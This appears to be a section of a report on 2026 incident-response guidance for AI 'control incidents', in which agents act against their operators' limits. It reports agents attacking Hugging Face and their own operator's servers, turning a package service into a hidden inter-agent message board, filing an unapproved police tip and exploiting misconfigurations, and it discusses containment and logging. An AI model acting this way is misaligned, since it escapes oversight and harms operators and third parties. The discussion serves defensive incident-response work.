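In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, guidance specifically for incidents without an attacker. It uses "super intelligence" where most documents would say "AI". The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An incident caused primarily by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor is therefore not a control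 incident.

According to the agencies, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. The Hugging Face attack was a control incident at OpenAI that caused a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without a break-in, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders without permission. The definition of a control incident includes implicit policies, so it could cover the police tip even though nobody had told the model not to submit forms.

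This is the closest match to learned behaviour in any of these documents, but it can be hard to apply. Planted and learned behaviour may leave identical records, so investigators might never find out whether an adversary was involved. The agencies' technical advice depends less on knowing that. They tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which is how a security team would prepare for a human intruder.

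The research agenda by Gekker and colleagues mostly concerns human adversaries, but it explicitly includes agents that become the threat themselves. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first in importance, and permission frameworks for agents third. Threat models for AI systems that attack the computers they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. The expert group was small, with 14 people at the workshop, so the exact order means little.

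Before the 2026 incidents, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covered the most extreme version of this threat, in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. The new definition of a control incident has a much lower threshold, so organisations can use it for events that end with a deleted database or a false report.

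### Responding before anyone knows the cause

Incident responders have to act before they can classify an incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face still thought somebody had probably directed an AI system to attack it. Waiting to find out would have helped the agents.

The previous autumn, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, had published a general guide, *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which adapts the usual cycle of preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review. It mentions failures without an attacker, such as a model whose accuracy declines as its data changes. But all six of its sample playbooks (step-by-step plans for particular incidents) cover attacks, such as poisoned data, prompt injection and stolen cloud credentials. A company whose agent deleted a database on its own would have to adapt one of them.

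Much of the advice would still apply. CoSAI's containment steps, such as disabling an agent's tools, returning to an earlier model and requiring human review, can stop harm whether or not there was an attacker. The framework also includes a sample chart of responsibilities, in which an engineer takes the model offline and an incident commander is accountable for that step. Clearer rules of this kind might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff respond to the June alert.

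The October guidance gives ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several of them address problems that OpenAI had in July.

- Organisations should restrict communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's agents had turned a package service into a message board.
- They should set criteria for near-misses, meaning events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. The scanning that set off the June alert would probably have qualified.
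- They should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI restarted testing on 7 July without knowing how the agents had been using the message board.

The agencies wrote the practices after the incident, so the good fit isn't evidence that they work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes a particular focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which describes the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. A business that only uses an agent may find some of the advice relevant, but it usually can't inspect the model's reasoning or change its training.

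Two of the practices can also conflict. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, which an organisation discards after each task so that agents can't leave anything behind for later ones, but they also recommend collecting and retaining evidence. Unless the logs are first copied elsewhere, discarding the machine destroys the record of what the agent read, which may be the only way to tell prompt injection from learned behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs.

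Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the October guidance leaves the organisations that agents attack dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair. Under the practices, an agent's operator should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, share information publicly and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. All of this depends on the operator noticing what its agent has done, which took Anthropic more than two months in the case of the police tip.

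Victims can turn to guidance on conventional intrusions, which now takes AI into account. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued advice in early December on defending against AI-driven attacks. This advice is written for attacks, whereas the October guidance that CISA co-wrote excludes actions directed by an adversary. After an incident like the one in July, Hugging Face would need the December advice and OpenAI would need the October guidance. Both would apply to a company whose agent has attacked the company's own servers, as OpenAI's did on 19 July.
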